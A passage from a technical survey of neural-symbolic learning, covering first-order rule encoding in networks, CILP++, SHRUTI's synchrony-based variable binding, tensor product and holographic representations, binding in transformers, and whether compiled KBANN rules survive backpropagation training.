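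Because the program is acyclic, the function brings codes closer together when b > 3. Suppose the codes of two interpretations first differ at level n. That digit contributes a difference of b⁻ⁿ, and the later digits can cancel at most b⁻ⁿ/(b − 1) of it, so the codes are at least b⁻ⁿ(b − 2)/(b − 1) apart. After one application of T_P, the results agree up to level n, so their codes are at most b⁻ⁿ/(b − 1) apart. The distance therefore shrinks by a factor of at least b − 2. It at least halves when b = 4, but isn't guaranteed to shrink when b = 3.

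Funahashi's theorem states that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function on a compact set of numbers (a bounded set that includes its limit points). The set of codes is compact, and the inference step is continuous because it always shrinks distances, so such a network can approximate one inference step. As in the propositional proof, Banach's theorem ensures that repeating the exact step leads to the model, whose code here is 0.2549.

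The condition excludes much of what people want first-order rules for. Because each level belongs to only one statement, a statement at level 50 can depend on at most 49 others. The pantry rule exceeds this limit if there are infinitely many rooms, since pantry(room 5) depends on adjoins(room 5, Y) for every Y. The usual definition of an ancestor, "ancestor(X, Z) ← parent(X, Y), ancestor(Y, Z)", is not acyclic either, because the conclusion depends on itself when X and Y are the same person.

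### From existence to an actual network

Funahashi's theorem doesn't provide the weights. Later work did, by cutting the program off at a chosen level. Up to level 3, the even/odd program has only three ground rules: even(0), "odd(0) ← not even(0)" and "even(1) ← odd(0)". The output then depends on just two input statements, so the function is constant on four short ranges:

| even(0) | odd(0) | Input code | Conclusions | Output code |
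|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0 to 0.021 | even(0), odd(0) | 0.3125 |
| false | true | 0.063 to 0.083 | even(0), odd(0), even(1) | 0.3281 |
| true | false | 0.250 to 0.271 | even(0) | 0.2500 |
| true | true | 0.313 to 0.333 | even(0), even(1) | 0.2656 |

No valid code falls in the gaps between the ranges, so the function can change there. Three steps are enough: up by 0.0156, down by 0.0781 and up by 0.0156. Replacing each step with a steep sigmoid gives a network with one input unit, three hidden units and one output unit.

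This construction proves the theorem again but is of little practical use. Each base-4 digit takes two bits, so a 32-bit number can hold only 16 statements, enough to say which numbers from 0 to 7 are even and which are odd. The hidden layer also doubles in size with each added level, reaching 32,767 units at 16 levels. The threshold network of Hölldobler and Kalinke needs only 16 hidden units for the same 16 statements, one for each ground rule.

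Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler (2007), in *Connectionist Model Generation*, work around the limit on precision by encoding an interpretation as several numbers. If one number encodes the even-statements and another encodes the odd-statements, the intended model becomes the pair (0.2667, 0.0667), and there is room for twice as many statements. Adding more numbers makes room for more statements, but if every statement had its own number, the network would again have one input unit per statement, as in the propositional case.

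Sigmoid steps do not work when the input code has more than one number, so the hidden units in this version act as prototypes. The possible codes fall into small squares (or their higher-dimensional equivalents), with a hidden unit at the center of each. The unit whose square contains the input outputs 1, all others output 0, and the active unit's outgoing weights store the answer. The compiled network needs one hidden unit for each combination of truth values it must distinguish, so its size still grows exponentially with the number of statements.

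### Training on even and odd numbers

The training method adapts Supervised Growing Neural Gas instead of using backpropagation. For each example, the winning unit moves toward the center of the smallest square that contains both it and the input, and its outgoing weights move toward the correct output. If a unit accumulates too much error, the program adds another unit in the part of that unit's region where most of the error arose. The program also deletes units that contribute little.

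In one test, Bader and Hölldobler compiled a wrong program, with the rules "even(s(X)) ← not odd(X)" and "odd(X) ← even(X)", and trained the network on examples generated by the correct one. With lenient criteria for deleting units, the error fell but the network kept growing, while strict criteria made the network shrink and the error rise. The original Supervised Growing Neural Gas soon stopped improving on the same task, although they warn that they may have set its parameters badly.

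They also deleted a third of the hidden units after 5,000 examples. The error rose slightly above the target but soon fell back as training continued. Finally, they trained a network from scratch, connected its outputs to its inputs and started it from five random points. Each time, it settled close to the intended model within six passes.

These tests show that the method works on a three-rule program whose correct answers the researchers already knew, but not that the network learned a rule with a variable. Each hidden unit stores the answer for one region of codes, so an example that teaches the network to conclude even(3) from odd(2) does not teach it to conclude even(7) from odd(6). No one extracted a program from the trained network either. Bader and colleagues considered first-order extraction a very open issue that would need "entirely new ideas". One suggestion was to compile many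 candidate programs and choose the one whose network had the closest weights to the trained network's.

### Equality tests instead of shared variables

*First-order Logic Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Guillame-Bert, Broda and Garcez, 2010) encodes individual terms instead of whole interpretations. Its system, PAN, gives every term its own whole number. If a, b and f have the indices 1, 2 and 4, for example, f(a, b) becomes 775, and simple arithmetic recovers its parts. A network could combine these numbers in meaningless ways, such as adding a and b to produce c if the three were numbered 1, 2 and 3. To prevent this, PAN has special units that treat each number as a separate dimension.

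PAN also replaces shared variables with tests. The rule "P(X, Z) ← P(X, Y), P(Y, Z)" requires the second argument of one fact to equal the first argument of another, and a fixed module checks whether it does. Backpropagation learns which tests matter but cannot change the modules. The learned rule therefore applies to any objects that pass the tests, which the prototype network could not achieve. However, people have to design the parts that handle variables and limit in advance how often each predicate may appear in a rule.

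### CILP++: flattening relations into features

CILP++ avoids putting variables into the network at all. It belongs to inductive logic programming, the field that learns first-order rules from examples and background facts. Systems in this field often begin with a bottom clause, the most specific rule that describes one example within set limits. França and colleagues use these facts to illustrate it:

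- mother(mom1, daughter1)
- wife(daughter1, husband1)
- wife(daughter2, husband2)

In the positive example, mom1 is the mother-in-law of husband1. Its bottom clause is "motherInLaw(A, B) ← mother(A, C), wife(C, B)", which happens to be a good definition. The negative example pairs daughter1 with husband2 and yields only the antecedent wife(A, C). CILP++ turns each distinct antecedent into an input unit, here mother(A, C), wife(C, B) and wife(A, C), so the positive example becomes the input (1, 1, 0) and the negative one (0, 0, 1). Backpropagation can then train an ordinary network on these inputs.

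CILP++ can also compile some of the bottom clauses into hidden units before training. These clauses come from training examples, however, so this differs from compiling a theory written by an expert.

França and colleagues compared CILP++ with Aleph, a leading system that searches for first-order rules directly. The Mutagenesis dataset is about chemicals that cause mutations, KRK is about chess endgames, and UW-CSE is about people in a university department. The other four datasets compare possible drugs for Alzheimer's disease. The times are in minutes and cover the full cross-validation. The CILP++ times are for the version that compiles clauses from 2.5% of the training examples.

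| Dataset | Aleph | CILP++, compiled clauses | CILP++, none compiled | Aleph time | CILP++ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 80.9% | 91.7% | 89.2% | 8 | 11 |
| KRK | 99.6% | 98.3% | 98.4% | 11 | 5 |
| UW-CSE | 84.9% | 66.2% | 70.0% | 46 | 9 |
| Alzheimer's, amine | 78.7% | 79.0% | 77.1% | 91 | 84 |
| Alzheimer's, acetyl | 69.5% | 63.6% | 63.3% | 486 | 260 |
| Alzheimer's, memory | 68.6% | 60.4% | 59.8% | 228 | 102 |
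| Alzheimer's, toxicity | 80.5% | 79.9% | 81.7% | 362 | 185 |

With compiled clauses, CILP++ was significantly more accurate on Mutagenesis but significantly less accurate on KRK, UW-CSE, acetyl and memory. França and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable. CILP++ was faster on every dataset except Mutagenesis. Stopping training early made it faster still, but accuracy on the memory data fell to between 52% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

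The UW-CSE result is worse than it looks because two thirds of the examples are negative, so a program that labelled every example negative would score 66.7%. França and colleagues had to restrict bottom clauses on this dataset to facts one step away from the example, because including more distant facts made the clauses too large. This restriction lost much of the relevant information. Adding artificial positive examples raised accuracy to as much as 93.6%, but no equivalent technique was available for Aleph.

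Compiling clauses made almost no difference overall. It helped on four datasets and hurt on three, and the average change was less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The network itself may not have mattered much either. Given the same features, the decision-tree program C4.5 scored 85.4% on Mutagenesis and 98.8% on KRK, each in about two minutes. The network did depend on the features, scoring only 67.6% on Mutagenesis and 72.4% on KRK with those from RSD, an older method of flattening relations.

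### What flattening loses

In the mother-in-law rule, C has to be the same person in both antecedents. Once mother(A, C) and wife(C, B) are separate inputs, nothing in the network represents the fact that they share C. Suppose another woman has two daughters and her son-in-law married the second. Her bottom clause could contain mother(A, C), mother(A, D) and wife(D, B). Logically, wife(D, B) plays the same role here as wife(C, B) did before, but it is a different input to the network, with its own weights.

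The loss also affects extraction. A rule whose only antecedent is wife(C, B) no longer identifies C. França, Zaverucha and Garcez (2015), in *Neural Relational Learning Through Semi-Propositionalization of Bottom Clauses*, acknowledge that this prevents sound extraction from CILP++ networks. They therefore combine antecedents that share a variable missing from the conclusion. For example, mother(A, C) and wife(C, B) become one feature, "A has a daughter who is B's wife", which makes sense by itself. This raised accuracy by about three points on three of the four Alzheimer's datasets and left it unchanged on the other, with fewer features on all four. They left extraction for later work.

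### Whether McCarthy's charge was met

Bader and Hölldobler called their system a major step in overcoming the propositional fixation. They had criticized earlier first-order networks for being propositional on closer inspection, but the same criticism applies to their own. Their mathematics covers infinitely many statements, but every network they built handles a finite list of ground statements and could be replaced by a propositional network, often a much smaller one. They showed that this limit can be overcome in principle for acyclic programs, but did not show a practical way to do it.

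CILP++ comes closer to what McCarthy asked for. It could take the rooms of a house one at a time, with inputs such as "adjoins a kitchen", and label each one, including the pantry. But a separate logic program has to compute those inputs first, so the reasoning about relations happens outside the network. If the house gains an upper floor and "above" becomes relevant, CILP++ can add inputs for it and keep its old weights, which is better than McCarthy feared. It would still need new examples and more training to use those inputs, whereas a logic program needs only the new rule.

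## Binding variables with synchronized firing and tensor products

To apply a rule with variables, a network has to keep track of which object fills which role. This is called the binding problem. Suppose a network has one unit each for "give", "John", "Mary" and "book", and turns on all four to represent "John gives Mary a book". The same four units would represent "Mary gives John a book". If the network also turned on the units for "Susan bought a car", the active units would also be consistent with Susan giving John a car.

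A network can store a fact permanently by giving it extra units, each wired to one role and its filler. Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning*, accepted this for long-term memory but not for conclusions that people draw in passing and soon forget. In their example, a version of Little Red Riding Hood, the wolf is about to attack, hears woodcutters nearby and decides to wait. To understand why, a reader has to infer that the girl would scream, that the woodcutters would hear her and come, and that they might hurt the wolf. People do this effortlessly within a few hundred milliseconds, although they may know millions of facts and rules. Shastri and Ajjanagadde concluded that the time needed must depend on the length of the chain of inferences, not on the amount of knowledge. Each step then has only tens of milliseconds to create new bindings, which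 they considered too short for changing weights.

### Binding by firing together

Their solution uses timing. Active units fire in regular pulses, all at the same frequency, and each entity has its own time slot, or phase, within the cycle. A role is bound to an entity when the two units fire in the same phase. "John gave Mary Book1" looks like this:

| Unit | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
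| John | fires | | |
| giver | fires | | |
| Mary | | fires | |
| recipient | | fires | |
| Book1 | | | fires |
| given object | | | fires |

It does not matter which entity has which phase. If Mary were the giver, "giver" would fire with Mary instead.

The rule "own(Y, Z) ← give(X, Y, Z)" means that a recipient owns what somebody gives her. Compiling it links "recipient" to "owner" and "given object" to "owned object". A role unit fires in the same phase as its input, so when "recipient" fires in step with Mary, "owner" does too one cycle later. If another rule allows owners to sell what they own, "seller" joins them after one more cycle, and Mary fills three roles using only one phase.

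The same two links serve every giver, recipient and object. Grounding the rule for 1,000 entities would produce a billion instances.

### Answering a question

Shastri and Ajjanagadde's most detailed version reasons backward from a question. Besides its role units, each predicate has an enabler, which is on while the network searches for an answer about that predicate, and a collector, which turns on when the network finds one. For each rule, links between role units and between enablers run from the conclusion to the conditions, and links between collectors run the other way.

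Each stored fact has a fact node, which fires only if it receives an unbroken signal from the predicate's enabler for a whole cycle. A role unit interrupts this signal whenever it fires, unless the entity stored for that role fires at the same moment and cancels the interruption. A fact therefore matches a question if every role the question fills has the same entity in the fact.

Suppose the network stores the facts that John gave Mary Book1 and that Mary owns Ball1. The question "Does Mary own Book1?" then runs as follows:

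1. Mary and "owner" fire in one phase, Book1 and "owned object" fire in another, and the enabler for "own" turns on. The fact about Ball1 does not match, because "owned object" fires while Ball1 is silent and so interrupts the signal.
2. One cycle later, "recipient" fires with Mary, "given object" fires with Book1 and the enabler for "give" turns on. "Giver" stays silent. This state amounts to the question whether anyone gave Mary Book1.
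3. The fact that John gave Mary Book1 matches. Mary cancels the interruption from "recipient", Book1 cancels the one from "given object", and "giver" causes none.
4. The fact node turns on the collector for "give", which turns on the collector for "own". The answer is yes.

If the network also had a rule that buyers own what they buy, the second step would check whether Mary bought Book1 as well, and would take no longer. The network has no signal for "no", so the collector staying off for long enough counts as "no", much like negation as failure.

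### Speed and capacity

*From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (1993), an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, calls the model SHRUTI. It states that a network can encode millions of facts and rules and perform a class of inferences in a few hundred milliseconds. The inference time is roughly the number of steps times the cycle length. With a 28-millisecond cycle, a chain of five rules takes 140 milliseconds, plus the time the units need to synchronize.

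The number of entities cannot exceed the length of a cycle divided by the width of a phase. In 1990, Shastri and Ajjanagadde assumed a cycle of 10 milliseconds and pulses of 1 millisecond. That allows ten entities, or about seven allowing for noise, which they thought fitted the limits of human short-term memory. Shastri revised the figures in *Neurally motivated constraints on the working memory capacity of a production system* (1992), after experimenters recorded synchronized firing in the visual cortex of cats. The slowest rhythms had a cycle of about 28 milliseconds, and a cautious estimate of the window within which two units count as synchronized was 6 milliseconds. Shastri put the limit at about ten entities, but these two values allow only four, and ten would need a window of less than 3 milliseconds.

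Timing errors also build up along a chain, much as activation errors do in KBANN. In one of Shastri and Ajjanagadde's calculations, each link shifts a pulse by up to 5% of its width. With seven entities in a cycle that has room for ten, a pulse can drift by about 20% of its width before neighboring phases interfere, so in the worst case the network can follow only four links. With five entities, it can follow ten links. Replacing each unit with a group of units would make the timing more robust.

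The basic network can hold only one temporary fact per predicate at a time. While it represents John giving Mary a book, it cannot also represent Mary giving Tom a car. Extra banks of units let it hold a few facts per predicate, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde thought three to five would be realistic. As an informal test, they invited readers who doubted this to read once that Susan loves Tom, John loves Lisa, Tom loves Mary and Clara loves Tom, and then to say who loves whom.

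### Rules that SHRUTI cannot use

When it reasons backward, the network can use a rule that repeats a variable in its conditions only if that variable also appears in the conclusion and the question supplies its value. The earlier rule for pantries breaks this restriction:

- pantry(X) ← adjoins(X, Y), kitchen(Y), adjoins(X, Z), dining_room(Z)

When the network is asked whether room 5 is a pantry, only X has a phase. The network can check that room 5 adjoins another room and that the house has a kitchen, but not that the adjoining room is the kitchen. In a house with a kitchen and a dining room, it would classify every room that adjoins another as a pantry. A network that reasons forward from facts can check whether two roles fire together, so it could apply the rule, but it would need two copies of "adjoins".

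The restriction also excludes general rules for transitive relations, such as "an ancestor of my ancestor is my ancestor". Shastri and Ajjanagadde acknowledged that this looks like a major limitation, but replied that people reason quickly about only a few transitive relations, such as which categories contain which, and that a network can store these as direct links. Their reply supports using SHRUTI to model quick human reasoning, but not to compile first-order programs in general.

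### Objections and later learning work

Bonatti (1996) argued that SHRUTI is heavily committed to a representational view of mind, on which thinking consists of operations on internal representations. Bonatti distinguished three levels of this commitment and thought that an extended SHRUTI would involve all three. The published reply accepted the first level and, in a sense, the second. It rejected the third because SHRUTI had already grown in several ways without changing its basic character. It also argued that the small number of phases was sufficient, and compared phases to temporary labels, which have advantages over a permanent label for every entity.

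Researchers also disagree about whether the brain binds by synchrony. On a rival account, units in the cortex slowly learn to respond to overlapping combinations of features, while the hippocampus quickly binds the elements of a particular episode.

The original model did not explain how a network could learn its rules. Wendelken and Shastri (2003), in *Acquisition of concepts and causal rules in SHRUTI*, proposed a method that uses the order of events instead of backpropagation. The weight of the link from A's collector to B's moves toward 1 when B follows A and toward 0 when it doesn't. Each step is smaller than the last, so the weight equals the fraction of A's occurrences that B followed.

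New concepts come from a pool of spare units that already have weak links to the rest of the network. Wendelken and Shastri tested this with the example of a soccer player who has to get the ball, approach the goal and shoot. Fetching the ball takes the player away from the goal, so the network needed a new concept for approaching the goal with the ball. They added seven spare groups of units for concepts and seven for rules, then simulated the three actions in the right order. The network recruited most of the spare groups. One new path was useful, one duplicated knowledge already in the network, and three were wrong. After the network processed a further series of events, the wrong paths were much weaker.

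They called the test preliminary. Its concepts, such as "near the goal", appear without roles to fill, so the test does not show that SHRUTI can learn a rule with variables. The method also assumes that the brain already contains many copies of the right basic circuits.

### Tensor products

Another solution represents roles and fillers as vectors, or lists of numbers, and binds them by multiplication. Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, published in 1990, defined the general method. Each unit in the binding network computes the product of one component of the filler and one component of the role. Together these products form a matrix, the outer product f ⊗ r. A structure with several roles is the sum of its bindings:

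T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Two dimensions are enough for the giver and the recipient. Let John be (1, 0), Mary (0, 1), "giver" (0.6, 0.8) and "recipient" (0.8, −0.6). John ⊗ giver has the giver's numbers in its first row and zeros in its second. Mary ⊗ recipient has zeros in its first row and the recipient's numbers in its second. Their sum is:

| | Role component 1 | Role component 2 |
|---|---|---|
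| Filler component 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Filler component 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

If Mary gives something to John, the rows become (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so the network can tell the two cases apart.

Multiplying the matrix by the giver vector identifies the giver. The first row gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for John. Multiplying the matrix by the recipient vector gives (0, 1), the vector for Mary.

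This works exactly because the two role vectors are orthogonal, meaning that their products, component by component, add up to 0. In general, unbinding role i gives

T rᵢ = (rᵢ · rᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (rⱼ · rᵢ) fⱼ, summed over all other roles j

Suppose "recipient" is (1, 0) instead, so that its dot product with "giver" is 0.6. The rows of the matrix are then (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and unbinding the giver yields (1, 0.6), or John plus 0.6 of Mary. Multiplying the matrix by (0, 1.25) still recovers John exactly, because that vector has a dot product of 1 with "giver" and 0 with "recipient". Such a vector always exists if no role vector is a combination of the others. In two dimensions, at most two role vectors can meet this condition, so adding the book as a third filler requires at least three dimensions.

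SHRUTI's table of pulses has the same form, with units as rows and time slots as columns. Separate phases are orthogonal, and phases that drift into each other interfere just as overlapping role vectors do.

### Nesting and holographic representations

In "Anna knows that John gives Mary a book", the filler of one role is itself a structure, "John gives Mary a book". If simple fillers have n components and roles have m, a structure with one level of roles has nm numbers. Binding it to another role multiplies each of these numbers by each of the role's m components, giving nm² numbers. A structure with d levels of roles has nmᵈ numbers.

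Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, developed in the 1990s, avoid this growth by compressing each outer product back to the length of a single vector. The operation, called circular convolution, adds up the entries of the matrix along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. In two dimensions, it turns f and r into

(f₁r₁ + f₂r₂, f₁r₂ + f₂r₁)

With the original vectors, binding John to "giver" gives (0.6, 0.8), and binding Mary to "recipient" gives (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (0, 1.6), which has two numbers where the tensor product used four. In two dimensions, the same operation also unbinds. Applying it to the sum and "giver" gives (1.28, 0.96), which is closer to John than to Mary but far from exact, so the network needs a list of known vectors from which to choose the nearest match. Applying it to the sum and "recipient" gives (−0.96, 1.28), whose nearest match is Mary.

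Longer vectors make the answer more reliable, but every level of nesting adds noise. The next table compares the two methods. The tensor product uses simple fillers with 100 components and roles with 10, while the holographic method uses vectors of 1,000 random components. The last column gives the typical similarity between the recovered vector and an unrelated one, on a scale where the right filler scores about 1. For a single chain of d bindings, this similarity is √(2ᵈ/1000).

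| Depth | Numbers in tensor product | Numbers in holographic vector | Holographic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 10 million | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 1.01 |

At depth 10, the noise is as large as the signal. Errors begin at shallower depths if there are many possible fillers, because one of the wrong ones will probably match well by chance. Specially chosen role vectors remove this source of noise, but other bindings in the same sum still interfere.

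### The charge that these networks stay propositional

Bader and Hölldobler called earlier first-order networks propositional, including networks for rules with several roles. They also wrote that holographic representations have considerable problems with deeply nested structures.

The first criticism is correct about what SHRUTI can express. With seven phases, "recipient fires in phase 2" is an ordinary true-or-false statement. Replacing each role unit with seven units, one per phase, and the two links of the ownership rule with fourteen would give a propositional network that draws the same inferences without timing. The number of phases also limits nested terms. Shastri and Ajjanagadde suggested giving a term such as "the mother of Tom" an unused phase, but each further level of nesting would use up another one.

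However, the criticism does not account for the saving in size. Fourteen links replace a billion ground instances because the phases are temporary and any entity can use them. A correction to one link also applies to every entity at once. In exchange, SHRUTI can consider only a limited number of entities together and use only certain rules.

Tensor products can share a rule in the same way. If the role vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the ownership rule is a multiplication by one fixed matrix:

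T′ = T (recipient ⊗ owner + given object ⊗ owned object)

T × recipient gives Mary, and the multiplication then binds Mary to "owner". Unlike the prototype network for even and odd numbers, the matrix works for any filler, even one the network has never encountered, because it acts only on roles. But a tensor product only provides the representation, so another mechanism must choose and apply the rules. Shastri noted that a rule system built on tensor products could apply only one rule at a time.

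Tensor products also handle nesting without noise, so the second criticism does not apply to them directly. But their size grows so fast with depth that a network of practical size can hold only a few levels. The criticism does apply to holographic representations, which keep their size fixed but have noise that limits the depth.

### Binding in trained language models

In all these designs, a person chose the binding mechanism. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no built-in units for roles or phases, yet they can answer questions about who gave what to whom. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that sufficiently large models add matching vectors, which they called binding IDs, to the representations of an entity and its attribute. These matching vectors resemble the shared phases in SHRUTI.

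In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on short programs in which a variable could equal a number or another variable. To find a variable's value, the network had to follow up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant ones. Early in training it output random numbers, then it relied on assignments near the start of the program, and finally it learned to follow the chain of assignments. Wu and colleagues altered the network's activations and found that it used them as an addressable memory, with particular attention heads moving values between positions. Training can therefore produce systematic binding without special units, at least on this narrow task.

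Language models trained on ordinary text seem to bind variables less uniformly. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks. Given "Ann loves pie" among similar sentences, a model can find Ann by her position in the list, but this becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists. The models then also rely on the associated word, "pie", and on a direct pointer to "Ann". A simulation that combined the three mechanisms agreed with the models' predictions 95% of the time. As in SHRUTI, binding becomes harder as the number of entities grows, but these models have no fixed number of slots, and no single operation in them corresponds to the outer product.

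## Whether compiled rules survive training

A compiled network is guaranteed to agree with its rules only until training starts. Training then raises three separate questions: whether the network still draws the conclusions the rules call for, whether each hidden unit still represents the statement in its label, and whether the initial knowledge still improves the result.

Whether a unit's label is still correct, whether the network still gives the same answers, and whether the rules helped training are separate questions. In the first road network, suppose we reverse the sign of every weight into "wet" and of its bias, so that the unit is on when the road is dry. If we also change the weight from this unit to "icy" from 4 to −4 and the bias of "icy" from 6 to 2, the network gives exactly the same answers as before, but the label "wet" is now wrong. The promoter rules gave training a better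 start, even though a network that kept obeying them would have rejected every promoter.

### Confident wrong answers

Compiled networks start out with confident answers, and Towell and Shavlik explain that standard backpropagation hardly corrects the wrong ones. It minimizes the squared error, ½(t − a)², where a is the output unit's activation and t its target. The slope of this error with respect to the unit's net input is

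(a − t) · a(1 − a)

The factor a(1 − a), the slope of the sigmoid, is close to zero when a is near 0 or 1. Rumelhart and colleagues considered the resulting tiny corrections an advantage in ordinary networks because they make the networks resistant to noise. In a compiled network, however, a unit's activation may be near the wrong extreme because a rule is faulty.

With cross-entropy, the factor cancels and the slope is a − t. The next table compares the two slopes' sizes when a compiled rule with w = 4 wrongly rejects a positive example.

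| Conditions that fail | Activation | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |

When three of a rule's conditions fail, the slope of the error is about 22,000 times larger with cross-entropy than with squared error. Towell and Shavlik found that cross-entropy shortened training and improved accuracy on new examples.

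But it solves the problem only at the output. Backpropagation still multiplies the error by w·a(1 − a) when passing it back into a hidden unit. This factor is 0.42 if one of the unit's conditions fails, 0.01 if two fail and 0.0002 if three fail. If three letters of a six-letter DNA pattern don't match, the unit for that pattern therefore receives almost no correction, however large the error at the output.

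### The distance penalty and frozen units

Towell and Shavlik also experimented with a penalty for moving away from the original rules, which they added to the error:

λ Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)² / [1 + (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²]

Here wᵢ⁰ is the value of weight i before training, and λ sets how much distance from the rules matters relative to errors on the examples. The penalty for changing one weight never exceeds λ. Moving a weight from 4 to 0 adds a penalty of 0.94λ, whereas a plain squared penalty would add 16λ. The pull back toward the starting value is strongest when a weight has moved by about 0.6 and very weak when it has moved by 4. The penalty therefore discourages drift but still allows training to override an antecedent that the examples clearly contradict.

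Its main purpose was to keep trained networks readable. Towell and Shavlik did not use it in their 1994 experiments, so KBANN's accuracy figures do not show how it affects accuracy, but they mention that it had helped in Opitz and Shavlik's work. Their rule extraction experiments instead used weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero rather than toward the rules. It multiplied every weight by 0.99999 after each example. The longest run they allowed on the promoter data presented about 95 examples 500 times each, enough to shrink an otherwise unchanged weight from 4 to 2.5.

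The other safeguard is to freeze definitional rules. Towell and Shavlik suggest that training should not change the concept of a "blot", the backgammon term for a single exposed piece. They froze the definitional units in their splice-junction network.

Freezing a unit fixes how it responds to its inputs, but it protects the unit's meaning only if those inputs are observed facts or other frozen units. If "icy" takes "wet" as an input and only "icy" is frozen, a change in "wet" would change what "icy" detects. Training can also remove a frozen unit's influence, because the links from it to trainable units can still change.

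### Whether units keep their meaning

Rules extracted from a KBANN network use the units' original labels, so a rule is misleading if training has changed what its units represent. Towell and Shavlik assumed that training does not significantly alter the units' meanings. They had examined trained networks and found the meanings usually quite stable, but gave no measure of stability. They also acknowledged that a 1986 paper by Richard Sutton suggests the assumption may not hold in general.

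Towell and Shavlik expected trouble when the domain theory lacks a term that the network needs. Training then adapts existing units to make up for the missing term, often changing their meanings a lot. Backpropagation makes this more likely because it passes errors back in proportion to the outgoing weights. In the earlier example of ice on a salted road, the slope of −0.92 at "icy" becomes −0.39 at "wet". A spare hidden unit with an activation of 0.5 and a link of weight 0.01 to "icy" would get only −0.002. At first, the unit that already has a meaning therefore receives a correction about 170 times as strong. They thought the system should at least flag rules from units that had shifted a lot, so that a person could review them.

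Some evidence comes from the rules that the M-of-N algorithm extracted from a trained promoter network. Every pattern unit started with links from all 57 positions, but the extracted rules for "minus-10" and "minus-35" include only positions in those two regions, so the labels still fit. The definitions changed much more. The trained network made no use of "conformation". Of the eight original patterns for the other two regions, only TTG*CA (where * can be any nucleotide) was extracted in the form the expert had written. Most of the others now allowed partial matches, and many counted certain nucleotides as evidence against a promoter.

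Fu's jaundice experiment provides a more direct count: every correct rule survived training.

### When wrong rules prevent learning

Towell and Shavlik tested the limits of repair on the MONKS problems, artificial tasks on which other researchers had compared 25 learning programs. Each problem divides 432 imaginary figures into monks and non-monks by head shape, body shape, smile, held object, jacket color and tie. In the first problem, a figure is a monk if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In the second, a figure is a monk if exactly two of its six features match their specified values, such as a round head or a red jacket.

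The researchers made five corrupted versions of the correct theory for the first problem and 15 for the second. They deleted, added or swapped antecedents in every rule. For the second problem, they also changed how many features a monk must have. They then trained networks on larger and larger sets of figures until both the network and the rules extracted from it classified all 432 figures correctly.

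With seven of the 15 corruptions of the second theory, the networks could not learn even the training data. Swapping one antecedent was enough to cause this, and so was requiring exactly four or five features instead of two. These networks got stuck in local minima, where no small change of weights is an improvement although better weights exist. An ordinary network with a hidden layer and random starting weights, though, reliably learned the same problem from 47% of the figures, or about 203. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that a network with bad rules would learn as if it had none.

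Saturation may explain why it mattered how far the theory's count was from the correct one. KBANN can express "exactly four" as "at least four, and not at least five". With w = 4, the unit for "at least four" has a bias of 14. A real monk has two matching features, which give this unit a net input of −6, and backpropagation passes back only 1% of the output error. If the theory requires exactly three features, the net input is −2 and backpropagation passes back 42% of the error. Networks that started from that theory did learn the problem.

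Some failures may have causes other than local minima. Some corrupted theories required "at least N" features. KBANN's usual translation turns such a theory into a single output unit without hidden units, and no choice of weights lets that network compute "exactly two". The missing hidden units would then be a bigger obstacle than the starting weights.

When training succeeded, it usually repaired the rules completely. The M-of-N algorithm extracted the correct theory in every successful case of the second problem and for four of the five corruptions of the first. The rules extracted for the fifth corruption contained several useless antecedents.

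### Networks that stay logical during training

KBANN lets the weights change freely during training and extracts rules afterward. Other systems restrict the weights or the structure so that the network can still be read as logical rules, or can easily be made readable that way again.

Harder and Besold (2018), in *Learning Łukasiewicz Logic*, start from a network for logic programs with the truth values true, false and unknown. Each statement has one unit for "true" and another for "false". All the compiled weights are positive, so turning on more inputs can never turn off an output. The network therefore settles within as many passes as there are statements. If training made even one weight negative, this argument would no longer apply.

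Logical Neural Networks, introduced in 2020, restrict the network's structure so that each neuron represents a statement or a logical connective. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes them as encoding a template for first-order rules and learning which rule of that form best fits a database. The network can be read as logic from the start, but it cannot learn a rule that does not fit the template.

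### Neural DNF-MT

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, trained networks to choose actions in games and mazes. Their design has a layer of AND units followed by a layer of OR units, with activations between −1 and 1. Training cannot set the biases freely, because the network calculates each one from the unit's weights:

β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

The network adds β to the weighted sum. A δ of 1 gives an AND unit and a δ of −1 gives an OR unit. During training, the size of δ rises gradually from 0.1 to 1, because the network may fail to learn any rules if the constraint starts at full strength.

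This constraint alone does not make a unit a true AND. The unit's net input equals its largest weight, M, when all conditions hold, and drops to M − 2w when one condition with weight w fails. A condition with a weight below M/2 can therefore fail without turning the unit off. To get exact rules, the program prunes the trained network and changes every remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6. For policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, Baugh and colleagues prove that the resulting network and its rules agree on every input.

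But rounding the weights can change the network's behavior. In one network, the OR unit for an action had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. When only the condition with weight 0.76 held, the unit's net input was −1.3 and the action stayed off. After rounding, the net input for the same case was 6, and the network output two actions at once.

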